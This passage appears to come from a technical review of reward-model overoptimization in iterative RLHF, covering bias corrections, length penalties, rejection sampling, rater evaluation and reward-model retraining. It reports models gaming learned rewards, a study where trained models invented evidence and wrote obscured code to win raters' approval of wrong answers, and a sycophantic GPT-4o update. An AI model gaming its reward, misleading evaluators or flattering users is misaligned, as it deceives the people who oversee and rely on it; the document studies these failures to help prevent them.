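Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias towards formatting. Deleting every pair that contained the formats removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. Training separate scores for quality and format worked better. It cut the preferences for bold type and lists from around 90% to 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy rose slightly to 72.8%. But these tests used fixed answers, so they don't show what a policy trained against the corrected reward model would do.

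Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is a serious gap. They study corrections aimed at a single feature, such as length. Suppose the reward is approximated on a test set by a weighted sum of features $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, where $g_i$ is the weight on feature $i$. A single-feature correction is any change that brings $g_i$ closer to zero. The standard example subtracts the feature's contribution:

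$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the test set, this correction removes the reward's linear dependence on the chosen feature and leaves the other weights unchanged. But the trained policy writes different answers, in which the same features may be related differently. A feature that was harmless on the test set can then become the easiest remaining way to raise the reward.

They classify each correction by comparing a policy trained with it to one trained without it:

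| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The classification counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. In the main proof's example of harmful substitution, correcting the first feature also makes the second less common. The classification is therefore broader than the idea that optimization pressure moves onto another feature, although the proof would also work if the second feature increased.

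The proof shows that no score calculated only from a fixed test set can distinguish these outcomes. In its example, the reward model gives equal weight to three features, but only the third contributes to true quality. The correction removes the reward for the first. True quality then rises if answers with more of the first feature tend to have less of the third, and falls if the two tend to occur together. How the two features are related depends on the reference policy, which can change while the test set and every score on it stay the same.

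The result also implies that in iterative DPO with a moving reference, a correction that helps in round one could do harm by round three, even if the reward model and its test results haven't changed.

### A shorter answer, but a worse one

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a frozen reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps.

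| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to identify correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a correct answer carries higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the difference.

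This is good evidence that correcting length can cause damage elsewhere, but weaker evidence for how it does so. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may have discouraged useful reasoning directly, rather than shifting the policy toward using confidence to raise its reward. The experiment also compared finished policies from a single training run at each setting and seed, so it doesn't show whether the problem would grow over several rounds.

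Correcting one bias doesn't necessarily worsen another, even when the two features are correlated. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model changed its answer to agree with the user. The penalty might have been expected to make the model more sycophantic because, in 14,375 answers from eight models to posts about personal conflicts, those that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for model and prompt.

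Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that subtracts a smooth estimate of how reward changes with length. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. The pooled result was misleading because training and best-of-$n$ sampling choose between answers to the same prompt.

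The effects on quality were mixed. Length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and improved in two others, while GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had fully succeeded. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure a stated set of other unwanted features, though these corrections may still have worked.

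### Does the argument apply to DPO?

A policy trained with DPO is the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem for its own implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues use this to extend their argument to DPO. If a developer corrects the implicit reward directly, the proof about fixed test sets still holds, provided that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the test results. If the developer changes the DPO loss or its data instead, that proof doesn't apply directly, but the classification still works because it requires only the policies trained with and without the correction.

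Park and colleagues' length-penalized loss belongs to the second group. With exact training, it would match the penalty in the GRPO experiment. But DPO training on a limited set of pairs may produce a different model, so the 15-point fall in TriviaQA accuracy may not occur with DPO.

The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. In an exact round, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling beta. A correction that shrinks the differences between rewards can therefore reduce exploitation just by weakening the optimization in that round. This effect disappears with the hard labels common in iterative DPO, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

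### Length penalties over many rounds

The earlier algebra shows how a penalty's side effects can accumulate. Let $\ell$ be answer length, $\alpha$ the penalty per token and $q$ any other feature. After $K$ exact rounds with a moving reference, a small increase in the penalty changes the average of $q$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = -\frac{K}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)$$

The covariance is over the final policy's answers to one prompt. A stronger length penalty makes answers sound more confident if shorter ones already do, and reduces accuracy if longer ones are more accurate. A fixed reference replaces $K$ with one, which limits the penalty's total effect.

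A slightly excessive length penalty can therefore have a large effect over several rounds. Suppose the penalty exceeds the reward model's actual bias towards length by 0.001 points per token, and beta is 0.1. In one exact round, the excess multiplies the odds that the policy gives a particular answer rather than one 100 tokens longer by about 2.7. After three such rounds, the factor is about 20. Setting the penalty once, on the original policy's answers, is risky because the relationship between length and quality may also change.

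Liu and colleagues' experiment still gives a reason to keep using length penalties, since their penalized policy beat the unpenalized one on most measures after three rounds. Those gains may be contaminated, though, and it is unknown whether the penalty contributed to the fall in GSM8K accuracy, or by how much.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers from an optimized policy, using at least two reference policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. In iterative training, a developer could repeat these measurements after every round and train a matching policy without the penalty. Comparing the two policies would separate damage caused by the penalty from damage caused by the extra rounds.

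## Does repeated rejection sampling show the same pattern?

Repeated rejection sampling can also raise the reward model's score beyond the point where people see an improvement, but there is less evidence of this than for DPO. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, trained translation models this way. A second round raised the score by another 5.3 points on one dataset, but human raters gave the highest ratings to policies trained for only one round. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained a chat model for 10 to 18 rounds, until the score levelled off, and its answers became at most 11% longer. The method seems gentler than DPO mainly because each round changes the policy less.

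### Imitation instead of comparison

The loss in rejection sampling is the same as in SFT, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and covers only the accepted answers. Rejected answers lose probability anyway, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the policy gives each answer a number $z_y$, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to $e^{z_y}$. A training step on the accepted answer $y^*$ then changes the logits as follows:

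$$\Delta z_y \;\propto\; \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] - \pi(y \mid x)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is one for the accepted answer and zero for all others. Every other logit falls in proportion to that answer's current probability, whether the answer scored second or last. By contrast, a DPO step raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. These descriptions are approximate for a real network, where changing one answer's logit also affects those of similar answers.

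If the accepted answers are the best of $n$, training changes each answer's logit, on average, in proportion to its probability among the accepted answers minus its probability under the policy. The changes stop once these two probabilities match for every answer. A round of rejection sampling therefore has a finite target, unlike a round of DPO with hard labels.

### What sets the strength of a round

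Some recipes accept every answer above a score threshold, so the threshold sets the strength of a round instead of the number of samples. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt pass, an exact round multiplies each passing answer's probability by $1/p$, which gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats from the policy before the round. Accepting the top 10% gives 2.3 nats, and the top 1% gives 4.6.

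Best-of-$n$ and threshold filtering behave differently when a developer repeats them with a frozen reward model. The sample counts of successive best-of-$n$ rounds multiply, as described earlier, so the policy keeps moving. With a fixed threshold, every answer passes after the first exact round, so a second round changes nothing. The developer has to raise the threshold to change the policy further, and the final policy depends only on the highest threshold.

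Raising the threshold can suddenly lower the gold score. In the earlier example with three answers, A is poor, B is good, and C is a rare exploit that the reward model scores highest. With a threshold between the reward-model scores of A and B, the policy answers B 95% of the time, and the mean gold score rises from 0.19 to 0.90. If the threshold is raised above B's score but stays below C's, only C is left and the gold score drops to −1.

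In practice, most prompts would have no sample of C, so they would drop out of training at the higher threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that a single threshold for all prompts can leave the harder ones without training data.

### A score that levelled off

Dong and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already undergone SFT on Anthropic's dialogues. Their frozen reward model had 3 billion parameters and agreed with the dataset's labels on 75.5% of new pairs. In each round, the latest policy generated $K$ answers (8, 16 or 32) to each of 2,048 prompts. They then trained the policy for two passes on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

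Training ended once the average reward had stayed roughly level for three rounds. This took 15 to 18 rounds with eight answers per prompt and 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32. The table shows the final policies. A higher sampling temperature makes the sampled answers more varied. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the dataset's preferred answers, so lower is better.

| Policy | Reward of the first round's selected answers | Final average reward | Length | Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | Perplexity |
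|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 0.77 | 145 | 0.250 | 3.78 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 161 | 0.230 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 158 | 0.237 | 3.95 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 146 | 0.263 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, $K=32$, temperature 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 156 | 0.258 | 4.03 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | – | 2.16 | 125 | 0.265 | 4.47 |

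None of these policies reached the average reward of the answers selected from the SFT model in the first round. If the policy had exactly matched the distribution of the selected answers after every round, 15 rounds of choosing the best of eight answers would have been equivalent to choosing the best of about 35 trillion answers from the SFT model. Part of the shortfall may come from the prompts, because the final rewards were measured on test prompts, and at the lowest temperature the policy did much worse on those than on its training prompts. Still, the policies evidently learned only part of what made the selected answers score well.

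Answers grew by 0.5% to 11%, but this is only weak evidence that rejection sampling resists length exploitation. Answers were capped at 128 new tokens, so they could not have grown nearly as much as in Liu and colleagues' unpenalized DPO run. PPO shortened answers while training against the same reward model, so that model may not have rewarded length much. Variety depended mostly on the sampling temperature, falling below the SFT model's level at the two lower temperatures and rising above it at 1.0.

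A small comparison suggests that quality was still rising with the reward. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred the $K=32$ policy 40 times and the $K=8$ policy 24 times, with 36 ties. GPT-4 preferred the $K=32$ policy 48 times and the $K=8$ policy 37 times. These margins could be due to chance, though both favor the policy with the higher reward. Dong and colleagues tracked the reward and the KL divergence in every round, but the raters saw only finished policies, so they would have missed a peak in quality partway through training.

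### A score that kept rising when human ratings did not

Gulcehre and colleagues used fewer rounds and much harsher selection. Their reward model, Metric X, scores a translation from the source sentence alone, without a human translation for comparison. The policy first learned from human translations. Each round then had two stages:

1. In the Grow step, the latest policy wrote between 25 and 1,000 translations of each sentence, depending on the dataset. The reward model scored them, and the researchers added them to the original human translations.
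2. In the Improve steps, the researchers discarded everything below a threshold and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. They then raised the threshold and repeated this on the same samples. The thresholds ran from 0.7 through 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 to 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, and runs with fewer steps skipped the lowest ones.

After each Improve step, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward score, which adds a little more selection for the reward model's errors.

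On German-to-English translation, the supervised policy had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step with four Improve steps raised this to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Training on the first round's samples without filtering them reached only 71.9, so most of the gain came from selection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends a similar control, training on randomly chosen samples to check that the reward model is helping.

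A second Grow step added a further 5.3 points with the same top threshold. It would have added nothing if training in the first round had made the policy match the filtered data exactly, so the gain suggests that the first round fell short of this. The last filter in that round admitted only translations that scored above 0.99, but the policy trained on them averaged 0.78 on new sentences.

Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised policy, but the raters ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. One Grow step gave the best human scores. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point. One version with a KL penalty did well with the raters, although plain imitation led to a higher reward.

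They also found two flaws in the reward model. The score sometimes rose when a translation repeated a sentence, and scores varied widely among translations that the raters considered poor. A high threshold makes the second flaw worse, because the poor translations that pass the threshold are the ones the reward model overrated most.

This is the same pattern as in DPO, and it appeared after only two rounds. But the raters compared only a few policies, so we can't tell from their scores whether quality fell steadily or just stopped improving. The translation models were also small, and their translations were at most 128 tokens long, so the result may not carry over to chat models. More rounds can keep helping when the reward is based on checking whether answers are correct. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes consistent gains over four rounds, although the model's developers still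 had to filter out endless repetition and overlong reasoning.

### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat models. Meta retrained the reward models as new human comparisons arrived each week. The first four versions used only rejection sampling, and Meta then added PPO on top. For each new version, the latest model generated several answers to every prompt, and the best reward model available at the time selected one. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers. Meta trained the smaller models on its selected answers, so they could have inherited any exploit it had learned.

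A remark about sampling temperature suggests that every version started again from the base model. If so, each version reused selected answers and better reward models from earlier versions, but not their weights. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) takes a similar approach in some of its experiments. It samples from the latest policy, which it reports was far more efficient than always sampling from the original one, and then retrains the original model on the answers collected along the way.

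Up to version 3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the previous one. Version 3 improved overall but struggled more than earlier versions to write poems that rhymed. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all previous rounds, and it says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. Meta noticed the decline in rhyming by reading outputs and gives no figures for the decline or the recovery.

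The damage here came from what one round passed to the next. If few of the answers selected from version 2 rhymed well, version 3 had little opportunity to learn from good rhymes. The repair changed the pool of answers but not the practice of selecting the highest-scoring ones, which makes excessive optimization a less likely cause. Nothing suggests that bad rhymes scored better than good ones, so this lost skill is not evidence of reward-model exploitation.

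Meta watched for exploitation in three ways:

| Judge | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | Llama 2 won more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after version 3 |
| GPT-4 | A smaller lead than under the reward models, but over 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters, helpfulness only | 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses for the finished 70-billion-parameter model |

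The lead shrinks as the judge becomes more independent of training, as expected if the policy had learned some preferences specific to the reward models. However, the human and automatic comparisons used different prompts, and the latest version was also trained with PPO, so rejection sampling may not have caused the whole gap.

Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model, trained on open-source comparisons, and saw no divergence from its main reward models. Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent divergence. The check was only partly independent, because Meta's helpfulness reward model had also been trained on open-source comparisons.

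That reward model was also weak at comparing answers of similar quality. It agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they considered one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw almost no difference. With many samples, the top few answers are likely to be close in quality, so the choice among them may depend more on the reward model's quirks than on which answer is better.

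Later versions gave more uniform answers to factual questions, which is usually harmless because such questions often have only one right answer. Their answers to creative prompts stayed about as varied as before.

### Slower exploitation, or smaller steps?

Smaller steps explain most of the difference. The RAFT policies gained less reward in 10 to 18 rounds than one exact round would have given them, so the reward had little opportunity to diverge from quality. When Gulcehre and colleagues optimized the reward harder, human ratings stopped tracking it after a single round. Rejection sampling that a developer found safe at one setting could therefore become unsafe if they raise the threshold or make each round more effective.

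Taking more samples is not harmful in itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the win rate against human-written answers on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, rose from 28.4% with 16 samples per prompt to 34.2% with 128. An exact round would move the policy about 1.8 nats with 16 samples and 3.9 with 128. Using a reward model that adversarial training had made more cautious raised the win rate to 38.2% with 16 samples, a larger gain than taking eight times as many samples with the original reward model. The experiment varied the number of samples in a round, not the number of rounds.

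Some evidence suggests that rejection sampling also does less damage for the same reward, but it comes from comparisons with PPO. In the RAFT experiment, the $K=8$ policy at temperature 1.0 and the PPO policy had almost the same reward, yet perplexity rose by 0.14 with RAFT and 0.69 with PPO. This comparison is not entirely fair, because RAFT trained the whole model and PPO trained only a small set of added parameters. In the ReST experiment, PPO lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while ReST lost none despite its higher reward.

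The three-answer example suggests the same could be true of DPO, at least in its exact form. One round of best-of-4 gives a mean proxy reward of 0.65, a gold score of 0.53 and a 4% chance of the exploit. Exact DPO at the same proxy reward has a gold score of 0.37 and a 9% chance of the exploit. But this advantage comes from using only the order of the scores. Iterative DPO with hard labels also uses only the order, so rejection sampling may have no such advantage over the recipes developers actually use.

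## Do human raters see the decline?

In a 2020 experiment, human raters judged summaries produced by heavy optimization against a reward model to be clearly worse than those produced by light optimization. When people compare successive versions of chat models, they usually report gains, but smaller ones than the reward model predicts. Raters can also miss a decline, because a policy may learn to please them without giving better answers.

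### An early peak in human preference

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of summaries, then ran PPO against it with a range of KL penalties. The resulting policies ranged from barely changed to heavily changed. Raters compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts.

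Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they preferred the policies with lower predicted ratings. The amount of optimization varied widely, with one policy moving 250 nats from the supervised model and the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy moving only 14.

Each policy came from its own training run against the same frozen reward model, so the decline did not require repeated rounds. The decline human raters saw also suggests that the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores is not just a product of using a model as the gold standard.

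Raters judged best-of-$n$ and PPO summaries similar in quality when their average rewards were equal. This counts against the idea that rejection sampling does less damage for the same reward. However, these best-of-$n$ policies only selected among existing answers, without any fine-tuning.

### Gains that fall short of the prediction

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained new reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. Each time, they collected crowdworkers' comparisons of answers from the latest policies and added them to the earlier data. They then trained new reward models and used PPO to train new policies instead of continuing from the last policy.

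Crowdworkers compared two models by chatting with both at once and choosing between their replies at every turn. They clearly preferred the models from the weekly process to models trained only on the earlier data. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons on each side. One policy's data came entirely from the original model, while the other's came in equal parts from the original model, rejection sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. But the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly policies and how much from rejection sampling.

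Bai and colleagues converted the reward model's scores into Elo ratings for snapshots of the final training run and compared these with Elo ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworker-based ratings rose substantially, but the reward model predicted a significantly larger rise. Part of the gap arose because the predictions used single replies to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test. Exploitation of the reward model may explain some of the rest.

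The reward model was also less accurate when both answers had high scores, though on ordinary pairs its confidence roughly matched how often crowdworkers agreed with it. The final version agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the weekly policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so this drop doesn't prove exploitation, but it does leave a policy more errors to exploit.

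Bai and colleagues noticed one obvious decline when they read the answers. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. An average rating over all prompts could have hidden the problem.

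*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats. Meta kept collecting new conversations and comparisons, and updated the model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In a series of comparisons between new versions and their predecessors, human raters preferred the newer one 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward model had predicted 53.6–57.6%. The reward model overestimated the improvement, as Bai and colleagues also found in their work, but the human ratings didn't show a decline.

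Meta also tested eight versions on real users for seven days each, and seven of them raised engagement. At version 12, engagement fell even though the reward model's predicted win rate exceeded 70%. Engagement is also only a proxy, since people may spend longer with a chatbot that doesn't benefit them.

The human ratings of self-rewarding models and Llama 2, described earlier, fit this pattern of real but uncertain gains.

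### Higher approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

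Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks raters tended to use.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
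|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the increase. The raters didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

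The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests, even when it failed most of the official ones.

This experiment compares each model before and after one run of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the gap between approval and correctness would grow over successive rounds.

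In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the reading experiment left the model little chance to improve honestly. The training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. Wen and colleagues defended this as realistic, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

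Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, giving the full passage to both models and switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments.

The criticism doesn't change the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after training, but it does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such persuasive errors. Being right is a good way to earn a high score when the reward model can check an answer against the passage, but persuasion may be the only way when it can't.

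### An update that users liked

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update included changes to memory and the freshness of the data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

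OpenAI's tests before launching the GPT-4o update mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy flattery in a brief trial even if months of it would leave them worse off.

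The episode can't show whether repeated updates made the problem worse. OpenAI describes each update as new post-training that starts from a pre-trained model, so a flaw in one version's weights won't necessarily carry over to the next. The April update also combined several changes, and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of sycophancy in earlier versions.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tests more clearly how strongly to optimize for user feedback. Its reward model predicted whether a user would react to a message with a "Love" emoji. The researchers trained policies with different weights on this prediction and tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. A larger weight produced more Love reactions, as predicted. But the most aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often react warmly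 to a friendly goodbye. Love reactions kept increasing, and the researchers found the problem only by examining the replies.

### When is a human rating independent?

A human rating measures both quality and whatever else pleases the rater. We can write it as $u = g + b$, where $g$ is the true quality of an answer and $b$ is the part of the rating that it doesn't deserve. By the earlier rule for exact rounds, the average rating changes at the rate

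$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g,r) + \mathrm{Cov}_t(b,r)$$

Human ratings can rise while quality falls if raters' overestimation of quality grows by more than quality drops. This may well happen, because a reward model trained on people's choices learns their mistakes along with their good judgment.

In the earlier example with three answers, suppose raters judge A and B correctly but sometimes mistake C, the exploit, for a good answer.

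| Exact rounds | True quality | Human rating if C fools 50% of raters | Human rating if C fools 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.45 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

If C fools half the raters, the final policy still gets a higher rating than the original, so comparing only those two would not show the collapse in quality. Rating the policy after every round would show its rating falling from round two onwards. If C fools 90% of raters, the rating rises in every round, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the collapse.

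An independent evaluation needs raters who can catch errors that the training signal missed. They may need more time, the full source text, better tests or a way to check facts. Recruiting new raters is not enough if they work in the same way. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with broken web links, and another group that never clicked the links would probably do the same.

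Checking a policy with a second reward model has a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores diverged later in training, which revealed some overoptimization. The researchers warned, however, that both models could share the same flaws. Nie and colleagues also evaluated new versions with two kinds of reward model, but trained both on the same preference data.

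The standard of comparison also has to stay the same from round to round. Raters' criteria can shift as they gain experience, so in most batches Stiennon and colleagues had them compare a supervised model's summaries with human-written ones. A change in those results would have revealed a change in the raters. Comparing every policy with one fixed baseline, rather than only with its predecessor, would also make a slow decline easier to see.

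Later rounds may need more ratings because the differences are smaller and harder to judge. In Stiennon et al., researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, but only 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Measuring a win rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 comparisons, even if they are all independent. That would barely distinguish the highest human win rate in Nie et al., 52.5%, from no improvement. Distinguishing the lowest, 50.2%, would take about 240,000 comparisons.

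Repetition across prompts, such as the stock opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories, needs a separate check. Nie and colleagues asked annotators whether a reply was "templated", meaning that it repeated a phrase or pattern found in other replies or conversations. Raters need to see several answers from the same policy to judge this, rather than one pair at a time.

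## Does retraining the reward model between rounds prevent exploitation?

Retraining reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. In the most thorough experiment, the gap between the proxy reward and the gold score narrowed over four rounds when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected and each new policy restarted from the SFT model. The gains faded after about three rounds. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor did not recover, even with a newly trained reward model. The experiment used PPO, not DPO, and very small models.

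Retraining is meant to keep the reward model's training data close to what the policy now writes. If raters judge the new answers and a new reward model is trained on their judgments, an exploit that worked in one round should score badly in the next.

### Four rounds with a new reward model each time

Wolf and colleagues tested this with a policy of 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating RLHF cheaply. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

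1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new proxy reward model learned from these labels. It had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and it always started from the same pretrained checkpoint.
3. PPO trained a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four.

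The experiment was a severe test because the KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost 0.02 points of reward. The gold scores of the first-round policies dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores at the same distances, regardless of which comparisons their reward models were trained on.

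### Which comparisons to keep

A developer who retrains the reward model has to decide what to do with comparisons from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all of them pooled, and on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round. Pooling gave the highest gold scores from the second round onwards, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling equally from every round did slightly better than using only the latest comparisons.

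These results help to separate the benefit of more relevant answers from the benefit of more data. A reward model trained on only the latest comparisons has no more data in round four than in round one, so its improvement must come from learning about more relevant answers. Pooling adds more data and more varied answers, since the fourth reward model learns from 4,000 comparisons of answers by several policies. The equal sample has the same variety but no extra data, and it gained little. Pooling therefore probably helps mainly by adding data, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more training data makes a reward model harder to overoptimize.

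The experiment didn't include a control reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement a larger initial dataset would have achieved without retraining. Bai and colleagues' test with equal amounts of data, described in the previous section, suggests that newer answers help.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average scores can hide errors on the few answers that a reward model scores highest, and those answers have a large influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled each set of scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policies it favours. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure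 of the difference between two distributions:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are proxy scores and $q$ and $q'$ are gold scores, all drawn at random, and $k$ measures the similarity of two scores, equaling one when they are identical and approaching zero when they are far apart. If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score is on average as similar to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the measure is zero.

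During each round, the discrepancy fell until the policy's answers most resembled those in the reward model's training data, then rose again as the policy moved further from its starting point. It rose fastest in round one. Retraining thus extends the region in which the reward model is reliable, but enough optimization takes the policy out of that region again. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration.

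The MMD ignores which answer received which score. If the gold scores were the proxy scores with their signs reversed, and the distribution were symmetrical about zero, the MMD would be zero even though the two models disagreed on every pair. In the final round, reward models trained only on the latest comparisons had a consistently low MMD, yet pooling comparisons across rounds produced better policies. A low MMD is therefore weak evidence that the reward model ranks answers correctly.

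### Can several reward models protect each other?

Instead of pooling the data, a developer can combine the reward models. This had already worked well within a single round. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the researchers trained five reward models on the same 46,000 pairs of answers, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. They flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways:

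$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

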